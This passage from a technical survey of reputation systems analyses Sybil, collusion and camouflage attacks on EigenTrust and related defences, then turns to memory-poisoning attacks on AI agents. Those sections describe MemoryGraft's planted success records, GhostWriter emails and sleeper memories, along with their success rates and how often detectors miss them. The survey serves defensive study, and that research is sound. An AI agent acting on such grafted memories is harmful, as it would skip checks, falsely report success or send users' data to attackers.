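| ServiceTrust | 162 / 122 | 183 / 173 | 383 / 272 | 1,211 / 902 |
| ServiceTrust++ | 62 / 91 | 173 / 164 | 149 / 125 | 1,147 / 1,039 |

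BetaTrust is a simpler method that uses direct ratings and does not pass trust along chains of peers. Under the spy attack, it let through about half as many fakes as EigenTrust, which suggests that these chains helped the spies. But BetaTrust failed against the crude attackers of models A and B, whom EigenTrust kept out.

ServiceTrust keeps transitive trust but reduces a peer's trust in a supplier when the two have rated other peers differently. A spy and an honest user rate almost everyone differently, so the spy receives little trust. ServiceTrust++ also blocks trust that falls below a threshold. Their results against models C and D suggest that EigenTrust's main weakness is its assumption that a good supplier is an honest rater.

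Attackers can get round this check too. When they rated honestly 20% of the time, as in the last two columns of the table, the number of fakes that spies got past ServiceTrust++ rose from 173 to 1,147. (Fan and colleagues call these variants E and F, which are unrelated to the 2003 paper's E and F.) In the marketplace simulation, Suzuki and colleagues also found that EigenTrust failed against camouflage and spies. The attackers' scores rose when the attack began and stayed high.

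### Disposable identities

Threat model E is a Sybil attack on the 10% allowance for newcomers, so the attacker's peers don't need a reputation. The attacker creates thousands of peers, uses each to send a single fake file, and then replaces it with a new peer.

The size of the allowance limits the direct damage, but false identities can still keep honest newcomers from earning a rating, because a newcomer must be chosen to earn one. If ten newcomers answer a request and nobody else has a score of zero, each has a 1 in 100 chance of being chosen. If 1,000 false identities also answer, the chance falls to about 1 in 10,000.

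Kamvar and colleagues suggest making each new identity harder to create, for example by requiring a puzzle that a computer cannot solve. Yahoo already used such a puzzle, called a CAPTCHA, which asked people opening an email account to read text from an image. Since the attacker discards each identity after one fake, they would have to repeat this work for every fake.

AI has made these puzzles easy to solve. Chong (2026) writes in *Perceptual Gaps* that distorted text is no longer an obstacle to current models. Halligan, the general-purpose solver introduced in *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?*, passed 60.7% of 2,600 visual challenges, which is enough for an attacker who can try again. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) calls existing defences "merely speed bumps" for AI agents.

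Some new puzzles worked better against AI models. Chong drew letters and digits using keyboard characters, and none of the models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, read a single string correctly. Newer models have since replaced those, and Chong was unsure how long such puzzles would keep working. A network could instead charge for entry, but that would shut out people who cannot pay. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found false identities inflating reputations in a working registry of AI agents.

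### One infected file in a hundred

In threat model F, a peer sends a virus-infected copy of a file at every hundredth request and the genuine file otherwise. Kamvar and colleagues state that EigenTrust does not address this attack. After 100 downloads by one user who notices the virus, the attacker's local trust is 99 − 1 = 98. An honest peer with the simulation's 5% error rate would have 95 − 5 = 90, so the attacker looks more reliable than an ordinary honest peer. If the user does not notice the virus, the attacker's local trust is 100.

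EigenTrust counts how many files were bad but not how much harm each one did. Kamvar and colleagues thought this was acceptable for the networks of 2003, where people mostly traded music and video, rarely shared programs, and the main problem was the large number of decoy files.

### Which attack suits which attacker

Camouflaged peers and spies are of little use to a record company trying to keep a new song off the network if they have to share genuine copies of that song. Disposable identities suit the company better, because they share only fakes and need no reputation.

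But EigenTrust scores peers, not files, so the company could earn trust by sharing old recordings it is happy to give away, then use that trust to spread fakes of the new song. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) studies a similar attack, in which an AI agent builds a reputation in one skill and exploits it in another. Scoring individual files makes this harder, because a supplier's old recordings would not directly raise the score of its new fake. The technology blog Freedom to Tinker described one system that scores files, Credence, in which users cast signed votes on whether a file matches its label.

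Spies are the better choice for an attacker who wants to spread many fakes and does not mind supplying genuine files. Users eventually give low ratings to the peers who send fakes, but the spies keep their reputations and can recommend new peers to replace them.

Someone spreading a virus may need to reach only a few victims. Model F suits this attacker best, because serving genuine files is little burden and the occasional infected file barely affects the attacker's score.

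## What colluders and false identities can gain

How much trust a malicious collective can hold under EigenTrust depends on its attack edges, the positive ratings honest peers have given to colluders.

### The limit on a collective

Let *T* be the colluders' total global trust, and let *F* be the trust that honest peers direct at them. To find *F*, multiply each honest peer's global trust by the share it gives to colluders, and add up the results. Suppose the colluders give trust only to one another and none of them is pre-trusted. In each round they pass *T* around among themselves and *F* arrives from outside, while the restart removes a fraction *a* of both. Once the scores have settled, another round leaves the total unchanged, so

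*T* = (1 − *a*)(*T* + *F*), and therefore *T* = ((1 − *a*)/*a*) *F*.

At *a* = 0.15 the multiplier (1 − *a*)/*a* is about 5.7, and at *a* = 0.5 it is 1.

In the four-peer example, the only attack edge runs from peer 2 to peer 3. Peer 2 has a global trust of 0.278 at *a* = 0.15 and gives a quarter of it to peer 3, so *F* = 0.0696. Multiplying *F* by 0.85/0.15 gives *T* = 0.394, which matches the colluders' total found earlier.

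Most of that total comes from collusion. If peer 3 rated nobody, EigenTrust would send peer 3's trust back to peer 1, and peer 3 would finish with 0.089. By passing trust back and forth with peer 4, peer 3 raises the pair's total more than fourfold. *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) puts the possible amplification at one divided by the restart weight, which is 6.7 here. The pair falls short of that because the trust it keeps no longer returns to peers 1 and 2, which leaves peer 2 with less to pass on.

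The formula also shows how much careless rating a network can afford. If honest peers give colluders a fraction *f* of their combined trust, then *F* = *f*(1 − *T*), and solving for *T* gives these totals:

| Share of honest peers' trust given to colluders | Colluders' total, *a* = 0.1 | *a* = 0.15 | *a* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 5% | 1% |
| 5% | 31% | 22% | 5% |
| 10% | 47% | 36% | 9% |
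| 25% | 69% | 59% | 20% |

These shares are weighted by the rater's global trust, so one careless rating from a pre-trusted peer can matter more than hundreds from peers with little trust.

### Why extra identities add nothing, and when they do

The number of colluders does not appear in the formula. Suppose the attacker replaces peer 4 with a hundred false identities. Peer 3 divides its trust equally among them, and each gives all its trust back. Each false identity ends up with 0.0018, and together they have the 0.181 that peer 4 had. Peer 3 keeps its 0.213, and *T* is still 0.394.

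The same holds for any other arrangement inside the collective. Because the colluders give no trust to honest peers, the honest peers' scores depend only on the restarts and on their own ratings. Nothing the colluders do among themselves can change those scores, so *F* stays the same too.

The arrangement does affect which identity holds the trust. An attacker who wants one high score does best if trust returns to that identity every second step. Its score is then 1/(*a*(2 − *a*)) times what it would get from the same *F* without any returns, or 3.6 times at *a* = 0.15. Peer 3 already achieves this with a single partner. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) likewise describes a cycle as the most effective attack on PageRank, and it takes one false identity and two links.

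Extra identities do help an attacker if they increase *F*. Suppose an attacker sends peer 2 two genuine files and five fakes. If all seven come from one identity, peer 2's local trust in it is −3, which normalisation turns into zero. If the genuine files come from one identity and the fakes from another, peer 2's local trust in the first is 2, so the attack edge remains.

They also help if the restarts reach them. When some colluders receive restarts, the formula becomes

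*T* = ((1 − *a*)/*a*) *F* + *P*,

where *P* is the colluders' share of the restarts. PageRank in its basic form, which Stannat and Pouwelse (2019) set out in *A Random Walk based Trust Ranking in Distributed Systems*, spreads the restarts evenly over all *n* nodes. An attacker with *k* false identities then has *P* = *k*/*n*. With 900 Sybils among 1,000 identities, the attacker holds at least 90% of the trust at any restart weight, even if no honest party has ever rated one of them. EigenTrust avoids this by sending restarts only to a fixed list of pre-trusted peers.

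### What a scoring rule can and cannot prevent

Douceur had shown that a network without a central authority cannot keep false identities out. One response was to bring back an authority to certify identities. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* covered 90 papers and found that about half either suggested certification or stated the problem without solving it. Another response was to look for scoring rules that make false identities useless.

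In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved that no symmetric rule can prevent users from gaining through false identities, except trivial rules such as giving everyone the same score. A rule is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings, so that renaming the users doesn't change the result. An attacker can defeat any such rule by building a complete copy of the network out of false identities. The copy and the original have the same pattern, so the copy of the top-ranked user must score as high as the real one. Even the lowest-ranked user can therefore own an identity that ties for first place. With evenly spread restarts, the copy also receives exactly half of all the trust.

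EigenTrust is not symmetric, because swapping the names of a pre-trusted peer and an ordinary one changes the scores. The theorem implies that a rule must give at least one peer special treatment of this kind to resist copies. Designers can choose which peers trust starts from, or let each user start from themselves.

For asymmetric rules, Cheng and Friedman gave conditions based on the paths or flows of trust from a chosen starting user. The best-known rule that resists false identities in their sense is max-flow. It treats each link as a pipe whose capacity is the amount of local trust, and scores each user by the most trust that could flow to them from the starting user. In the four-peer network, all trust that reaches the colluders must pass through peer 2's rating of peer 3, which has a capacity of 2. With peer 1 as the starting user, neither colluder can score above 2, although each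 reports a million good downloads from the other. A false identity that can receive trust only through peer 3 therefore cannot outscore peer 3.

That guarantee covers one identity at a time. A hundred false identities behind peer 3 could each have a score of 2, because max-flow calculates each score separately and reuses the same link's capacity each time. This matters only if the attacker can benefit from all hundred scores.

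### Getting work for nothing

In some systems, an attacker can gain by creating false identities. Seuken and Parkes (2011), in *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms*, studied networks in which members do work for one another, such as uploading files, and give priority to those who have contributed most. An accounting mechanism scores each member by estimating contribution minus consumption from members' own reports. Consuming work lowers a member's score, but an attacker can consume work through a false identity and lower only that identity's score.

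Seuken and Parkes proved that an attacker can get work for nothing under any accounting mechanism with four properties:

- Adding or removing a member who has dealt with nobody leaves the other scores unchanged.
- From the point of view of the member calculating the scores, renaming the other members changes nothing.
- There is some situation in which a single report from a neighbour raises a stranger above the default score.
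- Nobody can gain by misreporting their own dealings.

Suppose member *i* would serve a stranger *k* once neighbour *j* reported that *k* had done some work for *j*. If *j* creates a false identity *s*, *i* cannot tell *s* from *k*, so the same report about *s* must have the same effect. The fourth property ensures that *j* loses nothing by making the report. Member *i* then works for *s*, and *j* can discard *s* and repeat the trick with another false identity.

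Seuken and Parkes call such an attack strongly beneficial, meaning that it requires no work from the attacker or that the gain grows without limit relative to the work. In a weakly beneficial attack, the gain stays within some fixed multiple of the work.

Ten years later, Stannat, Ileri and colleagues at TU Delft disputed the proof in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (2021). They pointed out that *i* listens to *j* only because *j* has already done real work for *i*. Seuken and Parkes had not counted that work against the attacker's gain. If it is counted, the attack is at best weakly beneficial and the theorem no longer follows. Stannat and colleagues report that Seuken and Parkes agreed.

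Even with the correction, a slightly stronger condition restores the result. If an attacker can add false identities without reducing the scores of earlier ones, the total gain grows with each identity, while the amount of original work stays fixed. Max-flow has this property, so it passes Cheng and Friedman's test, which compares single identities, but fails the test set by Stannat and colleagues, which counts the total gain across all identities.

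Stannat and colleagues also gave conditions under which the attacker's total reputation stays within a fixed multiple of what honest work would have earned. Two of these conditions correspond closely to parts of EigenTrust. The first is that false identities placed side by side must not have a higher combined score than one of them would get alone. Normalisation ensures this by making the attacker divide a fixed amount of trust. The second is that the total score along a chain of false identities must stay finite however long the chain grows, which the restart ensures because it shrinks trust with every link. The remaining conditions limit what an identity can gain from being reachable by several paths, and require that no one's score be higher than the weakest link leading to them.

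A limit on reputation does not always limit the harm. Stannat and colleagues use the example of personalised PageRank, which restarts at chosen nodes, as EigenTrust does. Its scores cannot exceed 1, so no attacker can accumulate unlimited reputation. Yet an attacker and a single false identity that report huge amounts of work for each other can keep nearly all their trust between them, however much real work they consume, so they can consume without limit. Similarly, *T* in EigenTrust's bound limits the colluders' share of the trust at any one time, but not how many fakes they send over the years.

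Seuken and Parkes proposed a partial remedy that works with many existing accounting mechanisms. It recalculates each member's score with every possible group of up to *K* other members removed, and keeps the lowest result. If an attack uses *K* or fewer false identities, one of those calculations leaves them all out. Seuken and Parkes suggest *K* = 2 where an attacker might have one internet address at home and another at work but would find a third expensive. But then no member can earn a score through only one or two others, which shuts out many honest members in a sparse network. The method also takes a lot of computing, since 1,000 members and *K* = 2 give about 500,000 groups to try.

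Lying by real members is easier to deal with. *Accounting Mechanisms for Distributed Work Systems* (Seuken, Tang and Parkes, 2010) proposed ignoring all reports from members who are competing for the same work. With 50 competitors in a network of 100,000, this loses less than 0.05% of the information on average. This rule does not stop false identities, because an attacker can send reports from an identity that isn't competing.

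### How people cheated on Maze

Seuken and colleagues considered lying the more urgent problem in 2010, partly because one research group had reported not yet seeing Sybil attacks in practice. Users of Maze, a Chinese file-sharing network, were already using false accounts in 2005. Maze's developers at Peking University ran a central server that recorded every transfer, which gave researchers a rare view of a whole network. In *An Empirical Study of Collusion Behavior in the Maze P2P File-Sharing System*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues analysed a month of the server's logs, covering 161,000 users and 32 million transfers.

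Maze rewarded sharing with points, and users with more points got their downloads sooner. Users earned 1.5 points for each megabyte they uploaded and lost at most 1 point for each megabyte they downloaded, a difference they had voted for to encourage uploads. So two friends who each sent the other 10 gigabytes both gained at least 5,000 points without helping anyone else. Groups of three or more who did this were rare.

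A second method used the 4,096 points that came with each new account. A user would register a spam account, have it download from their main account until its points ran out, and then abandon it. At the standard rates, each spam account earned the main one about 6,100 points. Some users could have switched to a new account instead, but they would have lost their list of friends and their standing as a top contributor.

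Lian and colleagues looked for four signs of collusion:

| Sign | What the logs showed | How a colluder could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| The same files sent again and again | One user uploaded a 3-gigabyte disc image 29 times | Change a single bit of the file each time |
| Two users who trade mainly with each other | 73 of 28,000 pairs | Form a larger group and spread the traffic evenly |
| Many accounts on few machines | Up to seven accounts per machine | Use more machines |
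| Most uploads going to one machine | Seven heavy uploaders sent over 60% to a single machine | Use more machines |

The researchers could not prove intent from the logs, and their tests sometimes flagged innocent users. The repeated-file test flagged a user they call Ted, who was the month's biggest uploader and had sent 3.8 terabytes to people all over the network. The colluders were easy to catch because Maze had no defences and they had no reason to hide. In a longer report on the same logs, Lian and colleagues calculate that if a group of *N* colluders balanced their traffic, the trade between any two could fall to 1/(*N* − 1) of the total, which would defeat the test for pairs.

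### EigenTrust on the Maze logs

Lian and colleagues then calculated the scores EigenTrust would have given these users. They had no ratings, so they made each user's local trust in another proportional to the amount the first had downloaded from the second. They chose ten well-known members of the Maze forum, including Ted, as the pre-trusted peers and set *a* to 0.1.

Among the 9,568 users who had uploaded more than 10 gigabytes, 551 scored about a thousand times lower than others with similar uploads. This gap did not cleanly separate cheats from honest users. Of the 14 colluders the researchers had identified, one scored zero and some others were in the low-scoring group, but many were in the high-scoring group.

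One of those, a colluder called Larry, had sent 29.7 gigabytes, 29 of them to accomplices. Ted had downloaded 734 kilobytes from Larry, 0.59% of Ted's downloads that month. That one transfer raised Larry's score eightfold, from 0.0000082 to 0.000066, and moved Larry from 1,905th place to 334th.

The update rule explains nearly all of the jump. Ted was one of ten pre-trusted peers, so the restarts alone gave Ted a global trust of at least 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Larry received 0.59% of that, multiplied by 0.9, or 0.000053. The gain depended on the file's share of Ted's downloads, not its absolute size, and Ted downloaded very little. The users whose trust is worth most may thus be the easiest to win trust from if they mostly upload and rarely download, and a small file on an obscure subject could be enough to do it.

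Some of this comes from how Lian and colleagues applied the method. Kamvar and colleagues' formula counts a download only if the user was satisfied with it, and ignores its size. But Larry was cheating on points, and nothing in the logs suggests that the files were bad. Larry's file may well have been genuine, in which case Ted would have rated it well.

EigenTrust also gave low scores to users who deserved better. Wayne, a heavy uploader at a university, had served 722 accounts, most of them at the same university. Its members downloaded 15 terabytes from one another and 5.6 terabytes from outside, but uploaded only 172 gigabytes to outsiders. Outsiders therefore gave them little trust, and everyone at the university scored badly, including those who had contributed most.

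In EigenTrust, a close community with few links to the outside looks much like a malicious collective, but ends up with less trust for the same inflow. A collective that keeps all its trust holds nine times its inflow at *a* = 0.1. Wayne's university got about 27% of its downloads from outside, and so gave away about that share of its trust. If every member gave away that share, the university would hold only 2.6 times its inflow. Lian, Peng and colleagues estimate in *Robust Incentives via Multi-level Tit-for-tat* that about 5% of Maze users belonged to such communities.

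Their proposed solution was for Maze users to give priority to people they had downloaded from, then to people whom those people had downloaded from, and to use EigenTrust's global score only for everyone else. In a simulation based on the logs, direct experience covered only about 3% of traffic. Adding the second group raised this to about 60%, so the other 40% still depended on the global score and was subject to its problems.

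In tests on the following two weeks of requests, Larry lost the advantage with 57 of the 73 users he tried to download from. Of the three users Wayne asked for files at Wayne's own university, two now gave Wayne higher priority, but most outsiders still did not. Lian and colleagues considered max-flow ideal in principle for this purpose but thought it would take far too much computation on a network of Maze's size.

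A simple measure, the share of a user's traffic that went to one machine, caught colluders better than EigenTrust did. All 14 known colluders scored high on it, while Wayne and another local distributor scored low. It works because colluders can create accounts for free but have to pay for more computers. Lian and colleagues could not yet use it on the live network because shared and changing internet addresses made it hard to tell which accounts were on which machine.

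### Limiting what an attack edge can carry

If attack edges are as easy to create as Larry's, a random walk gives little protection. Stannat and Pouwelse tested this by connecting a random network of 500 honest nodes to 1,000 Sybils with up to 500 attack edges, some of them directly from the node where the walks began. Among the nodes that the walks reached, the ranking misclassified about 35% of Sybils as honest and about 30% of honest nodes as Sybils, averaged over all possible cut-offs. They used only 200 walks, which caused some of the errors, but they concluded that the method was not Sybil-resistant in practice.

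Designers can respond by making attack edges harder to get or by limiting the benefit of each one. Any such limit also affects honest users. In *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense*, Farach-Colton, Farach-Colton and colleagues (2018) describe the problem as a game between rankers and spammers and judge a ranking by its resistance to spam and its distortion.

SumUp limits an attacker to about one vote per attack edge. Tran and colleagues designed it for sites where users vote on articles or videos. A trusted account called the vote collector gathers votes through a network of links between users who know each other. Each vote follows a path to the collector and uses one unit of capacity on every link along it. If every link had a capacity of one, an attacker with ten attack edges could cast at most ten votes, however many false identities the attacker created. But the collector could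 then receive no more votes than it had links.

SumUp avoids this problem by giving links near the collector more capacity. The collector hands out a limited number of tickets, which spread outwards from link to link until they run out. Each link's capacity is the number of tickets that passed along it plus one. Links that the tickets don't reach have a capacity of one, and most attack edges should be among them, because attackers have few links and honest users have many. SumUp sets the number of tickets according to how many honest users are voting. On Digg, a news site, 99% of popular articles had fewer than 4,000 votes, equal to about 1% of active users, so a small number of tickets is usually enough.

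In simulations on the social networks of YouTube and Flickr, SumUp collected more than 90% of honest votes. Tran and colleagues also applied it to Digg's voting records, where it flagged hundreds of articles that the site had marked as popular. After checking a sample by hand, they estimated that at least half of the flagged articles showed strong evidence of a Sybil attack.

An attack edge close to the collector can carry many more votes. To limit this, SumUp lets the collector report bogus votes, then reduces the capacity of the links that carried them. It penalizes links because an attacker can freely replace an identity but cannot easily replace an attack edge. It also gives no reward for good votes, so attackers cannot build up influence by voting honestly on things they don't care about. This removes the incentive for the camouflage that worked against EigenTrust.

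SumUp's guarantee is much firmer than EigenTrust's, but its scope is narrower, because SumUp counts votes on one item and does not rate how trustworthy users are. It needs a trusted collector, and its main version needs a central authority that knows the whole network. Its most important assumption is that links are hard to obtain. Tran and colleagues require both users to agree to a link and expect it to reflect a relationship outside the site. A download from a stranger on Maze would not qualify, so a file-sharing network would have to ask its users for a separate list of people they know.

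MeritRank keeps the random walk and reduces the value of trust in three ways, which Nasrulin and colleagues call decays. Transitivity decay ends the walk with a fixed probability at each step, much like EigenTrust's restart weight. Connectivity decay reduces the score of any node that nearly all walks reach through the same intermediate node, since false identities usually depend on one such node. Epoch decay makes older feedback count for less.

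Nasrulin and colleagues tested these on 153 weeks of activity from the forum of MakerDAO, an organisation that runs a cryptocurrency. The network had 2,057 nodes. The attacker was one of the ten most reputable users. Trust entered the network through those ten, so this attacker already had the trust that Larry had to get from Ted. With a transitivity decay of 0.4, the attacker's gain reached a limit that adding more false identities did not raise. Connectivity decay lowered that limit further and distorted the other users' scores less than transitivity decay did.

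Epoch decay increased the attacker's gain, which was smallest with no decay at all. Discounting old ratings can keep an attacker from benefiting for years from a little early good behavior, but it also gives more weight to new feedback, which the attacker could produce every week by adding identities.

MeritRank limits what an attacker can gain without trying to identify the attacker, so honest users in the same position receive the same penalty. An honest newcomer whom only one member has rated looks just like a false identity behind a gateway, and a connectivity decay of 0.5 would halve both their scores. The newcomer can escape the penalty by earning ratings from other parts of the network, but an attacker can also escape it by linking every false identity to two gateways that have good ratings from different members.

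## How a grafted memory is written and retrieved

Under EigenTrust, few users will choose an attacker's files until a trusted peer has rated the attacker well. An experience store has no such check. The agent treats whatever it saved as a past success, so an attacker only has to get a record saved. Srivastava and He called this attack MemoryGraft and in December 2025 published a test of it on DataInterpreter, a MetaGPT agent that analyses data by writing and running code.

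### From a document to a later task

The attack starts with an ordinary-looking document, such as a README file or a page of working notes. Most of it describes sensible ways to handle data, but it also contains a block of code. Srivastava and He assume that the agent runs code it finds in documents. When it does, the code builds a set of records and saves them where the agent looks for past successes.

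Most of these records give sound advice. A few pair an equally ordinary request with an unsafe shortcut, such as skipping a check, marking a job as successful regardless of the result, running a script from the internet or uploading data to an outside address. These unsafe records are labelled as validated and safe, and the sound records around them make them hard to spot.

Later, perhaps in another user's session, someone asks for a routine job, and the agent retrieves a grafted record as an example of what worked before. If the model imitates the record, the agent takes the shortcut, and if the job then counts as a success, the agent saves a new record that includes the shortcut. This attack doesn't need anyone to type a trigger phrase, as some earlier attacks on agent memory did.

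Normally an agent saves a record after completing a task and judging it successful. Here the code wrote finished records directly, without a task or a verdict. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on memory, calls an attack content poisoning if it controls what enters the memory, and evidence poisoning if it corrupts the experiences from which the agent forms its memories. A check on whether a task took place could expose a forged record, but it would not catch a bad lesson from a real task. Srivastava and He propose such a check, in which agents sign the records of tasks they actually completed.

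### Twelve test requests

Srivastava and He filled the store with 100 sound records and 10 poisoned ones, and ran the agent on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They wrote 12 ordinary requests about cleaning data, anonymising it, reporting results and similar work. Each search returned the three closest records. Over the 12 requests the agent retrieved 48 records, of which 23, or 47.9%, were poisoned. Poisoned records made up 9.1% of the store, so 48 records picked at random would have included about four.

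DataInterpreter uses every record that either its word search or its embedding search returns, so a poisoned record needs to rank high in only one of them. If each search independently picked a given record for 30% of requests, the agent would retrieve it for 51%. Sound records benefit in the same way, but an attacker can exploit this deliberately by giving one record the words that users are likely to type and phrasing another to match the meaning of many requests. If the agent used only records that both searches returned, a poisoned record would have to rank high in both, but the agent would also miss useful records that only one search can find.

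Srivastava and He consider this double search a key reason for their result, but they give only the combined figure. If both searches ran for every request, they returned 72 results, of which 48 were distinct. The second search would then have added about one record per request, so a single search would probably have retrieved most of the poisoned records.

The 47.9% is a share of retrieved records. Srivastava and He conclude that the agent went on to adopt unsafe shortcuts, but they don't report how often it did. They wrote both the requests and the poisoned records, on overlapping subjects, so the figure depends heavily on how closely they matched the two. The attacker's code also supplied the sound records, so no real history of past work competed with the poisoned ones.

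The attacker must also know which documents and scripts the agent will read, a demanding requirement that Srivastava and He acknowledge. The agent must then run the code it finds there, and an attacker who can arrange that could upload the user's data immediately. Writing to the memory store also lets the attacker affect later sessions and other users. This makes defence harder, because code that can write to the store might be able to change trust scores kept beside it.

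### Getting written without running code

Whether grafted memories are a problem outside this set-up depends on how often agents write a false memory, how often they retrieve it later, and how often they act on it. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) explains why researchers should measure these rates separately. An agent may lose the harmful part of a text when summarising it. Even if that part survives, the memory may never match a later request, and the agent may not act on it if it does. Srivastava and He measured only retrieval, and in their set-up the false memory was certain to be written once the code ran.

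Agents also write to memory in ways that need no code. Dash and colleagues identify four:

- The agent obeys an instruction to remember something.
- It follows a standing rule from its developers to save anything useful.
- It summarises a long session when it runs short of room.
- It turns a completed task into a reusable procedure.

Text an attacker planted in a web page or file can influence all four. Dash and colleagues list nine weaknesses that make this possible. The three that matter most for false successes are that models cannot reliably tell which source a passage came from, rules about what to save are vague, and nothing checks an entry between the decision to save it and the saving.

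Dash and colleagues ran the 3,240 test cases in their benchmark, MPBench, on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. The type of attack closest to MemoryGraft is a made-up account of a past success, formatted like one of the agent's own records. OpenClaw saved it in 32% of cases and HERMES, which has a looser rule about what to save, in 73%. Dash and colleagues conclude that using memory freely makes agents better at long tasks but also easier to poison.

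Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, fault earlier attacks for unrealistic set-ups. AgentPoison and MINJA give the attacker direct access to the memory or the agent. Zombie Agents requires the agent to store the same text hundreds of times, which simple deduplication would prevent. They also object that Srivastava and He tested MemoryGraft on their own implementation of an agent. That objection is only partly fair. DataInterpreter already existed and ran with its standard settings, but the attack had built the store it searched.

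In Torres and colleagues' GhostWriter attack, an outsider sends an email or a calendar invitation to an office assistant that saves what it reads. The researchers tried 16 scenarios on five memory systems and four models, after filling each memory with a simulated working week. The assistants saved the false memory about 98% of the time. The failures came from Mem0 and ExpeL, which rewrite what they read before saving it. The researchers had to adapt all five systems to office work, so they did not test finished products.

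Looking for planted commands catches only some of these attacks. PromptArmor, a defence that asks a language model to find such commands, detected 84% of the MPBench attacks that contained obvious signs and 43% of those that did not. It detected 85% of GhostWriter emails with a commanding tone, but only 6% of those that stated a false fact or made a polite request.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) describes an attack called sleeper memory poisoning, in which a doctored document leads an assistant to save a false memory about its user, such as a preferred brand or a rule for handling files. The memory has no effect until a later conversation brings it up. Results differed widely among the six models tested, all current in spring 2026. When the models controlled their own memory, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the false memories meant to sway its conversation and 91.5% of those meant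 to change its actions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2% and 6.5%.

Those figures depend on an attack text that one language model refined using feedback from another. A simpler attack, which hid the false memory in a fake user review, succeeded on GPT-5.5 less than 5% of the time. GPT-5.5's rates also fell, to 75.0% and 46.5%, when a separate program decided what to save. That program never saw the document, so the attack worked only if the assistant repeated the false claim in its answer. Pulipaka and colleagues also took 25 attacks that had worked in their tests to the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 succeeded on each.

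### What brings a false memory back

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed false memories through long series of tasks involving office work, travel, banking and messaging. They added one malicious instruction, such as to send $10 to a certain account, to something the agent read during the first task. The attacker did nothing more, and the agent carried only its memory from one task to the next. The table gives results for five memory systems running on GPT-5.6-Luna, in series that stayed within one kind of work. "Written" includes reworded and partial copies.

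| Memory system | Written (% of series) | Retrieved (% of later tasks) | Acted upon (% of tasks where retrieved) | Acted upon (% of all later tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99 | 90 | 23 | 21 |
| Graphiti | 98 | 33 | 23 | 8 |
| Letta | 99 | 65 | 24 | 15 |
| Mem0 | 61 | 57 | 14 | 8 |
| Memora | 98 | 86 | 24 | 20 |

Four of the five systems almost always wrote the poison, but they retrieved it at very different rates. A-MEM searches notes that preserve much of each session's text, so it tends to retrieve the instruction too. Graphiti stores the full text but returns short facts about how people and things are related. In one banking series, it stored the instruction word for word, but the facts it returned did not include it.

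Competition from other memories also makes a poisoned memory less likely to be retrieved. In a harder test, Yang and colleagues mixed all four kinds of work and first filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations. A-MEM then retrieved the poison in 38% of later tasks and Letta in 8%. A real store with thousands of records might likewise return fewer grafted memories than the 110-record store in the MemoryGraft test. Even so, in 45% of the series with Memora, the agent carried out the attacker's instruction at least once.

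Competition from other memories helps less when the poison closely resembles the requests. When Pulipaka and colleagues had a language model choose which memories to use, it picked the false one for 90–98% of later requests related to it and 3–19% of unrelated ones. An embedding search with no minimum score always returned the five closest of 40 to 60 memories, however poor the match. Even for unrelated requests, it returned 98–99% of the false memories about how the agent should act, apparently because instructions for an agent resemble almost any request to one.

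### How often agents act on what they retrieve

In the MemoryDojo table, agents acted on the poison in at most about a quarter of the tasks where they retrieved it. The instruction usually had nothing to do with the user's request, which may have made it easier to ignore. Yang and colleagues then had a language model rewrite the poison repeatedly, using the results of trial runs on other tasks. For Letta, the share of retrievals that led to action rose from 24% to 64%, while the retrieval rate rose only from 65% to 72%.

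False successes seem to influence agents less than false facts or commands do. After writing a false success to memory, OpenClaw acted on it in 12% of MPBench cases and HERMES in 35%. The HERMES rate was the lowest of the six types of attack on that agent, compared with up to 93% for planted commands. Dash and colleagues call this the retrieval success rate, but it counts changes in behaviour. Including attempts where the false success was never written to memory, about 4% changed OpenClaw's behaviour and 26% changed that of HERMES. HERMES puts a copy of its memory into the prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves a memory only if it searches.

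Torres and colleagues similarly found that agents acted on GhostWriter's false memories about 60% of the time on average. The rates were lowest for ExpeL, at 28% to 63% depending on the model. ExpeL stores records of past runs, so it is the closest of the five systems to an experience store. They suggest that it treats memories as examples to consider rather than as facts. That may not protect it from MemoryGraft, whose records are designed to look like good examples. ExpeL also followed 92% of the planted commands in a standard test.

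Sleeper memories had a stronger effect. When a related request brought up a false memory about how to act, the six models followed it in 60% to 89% of cases. The conference abstract of *Hidden in Memory* describes this range as a share of successful injections, but the paper's tables show that it covers only memories already in the model's context. Across all three stages, 3% to 66% of attempts changed what the agent did on a related request.

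Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most cautious model at the writing stage, often refusing openly and warning the user about the document. Yet it acted on 60% of the false memories the researchers placed in its context. Its caution seems to have applied far more to outside documents than to its own memory, where the same claim no longer looked like outside text. Pulipaka and colleagues think false memories work best when they resemble useful background, because the model can follow them while still appearing to do what the user asked. A grafted record has the same advantage because it offers a way to do the task the user requested.

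*SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few papers to measure how MemoryGraft changes behaviour. They adapted the attack to two agents that condense 15 past experiences into a written skill, and tested each agent on three kinds of task. The attack caused the intended failures in 12% to 55% of cases. On the coding task, overall accuracy rose slightly, so an owner watching only the agent's results would have seen nothing wrong. These agents follow a general rule drawn from many records, so the figures may not hold for an agent that imitates single records. MemoryGraft has become a common test for defences, and *DriftGuard* (2026) uses it alongside sleeper memories.

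### Copies and genuine successes

A false memory can also produce new ones. Yang and colleagues checked whether the poison an agent retrieved was the original entry or a later one. Depending on the memory system, agents retrieved at least one later entry in 18% to 40% of the tasks where they retrieved any poison. The researchers excluded retrieved memories from what the agent saved after each task, so the later entries came from what the agent said and did after retrieving the poison, or from the memory system rewriting its older notes. With the refined poison, the share for A-MEM rose from 40% to 63%.

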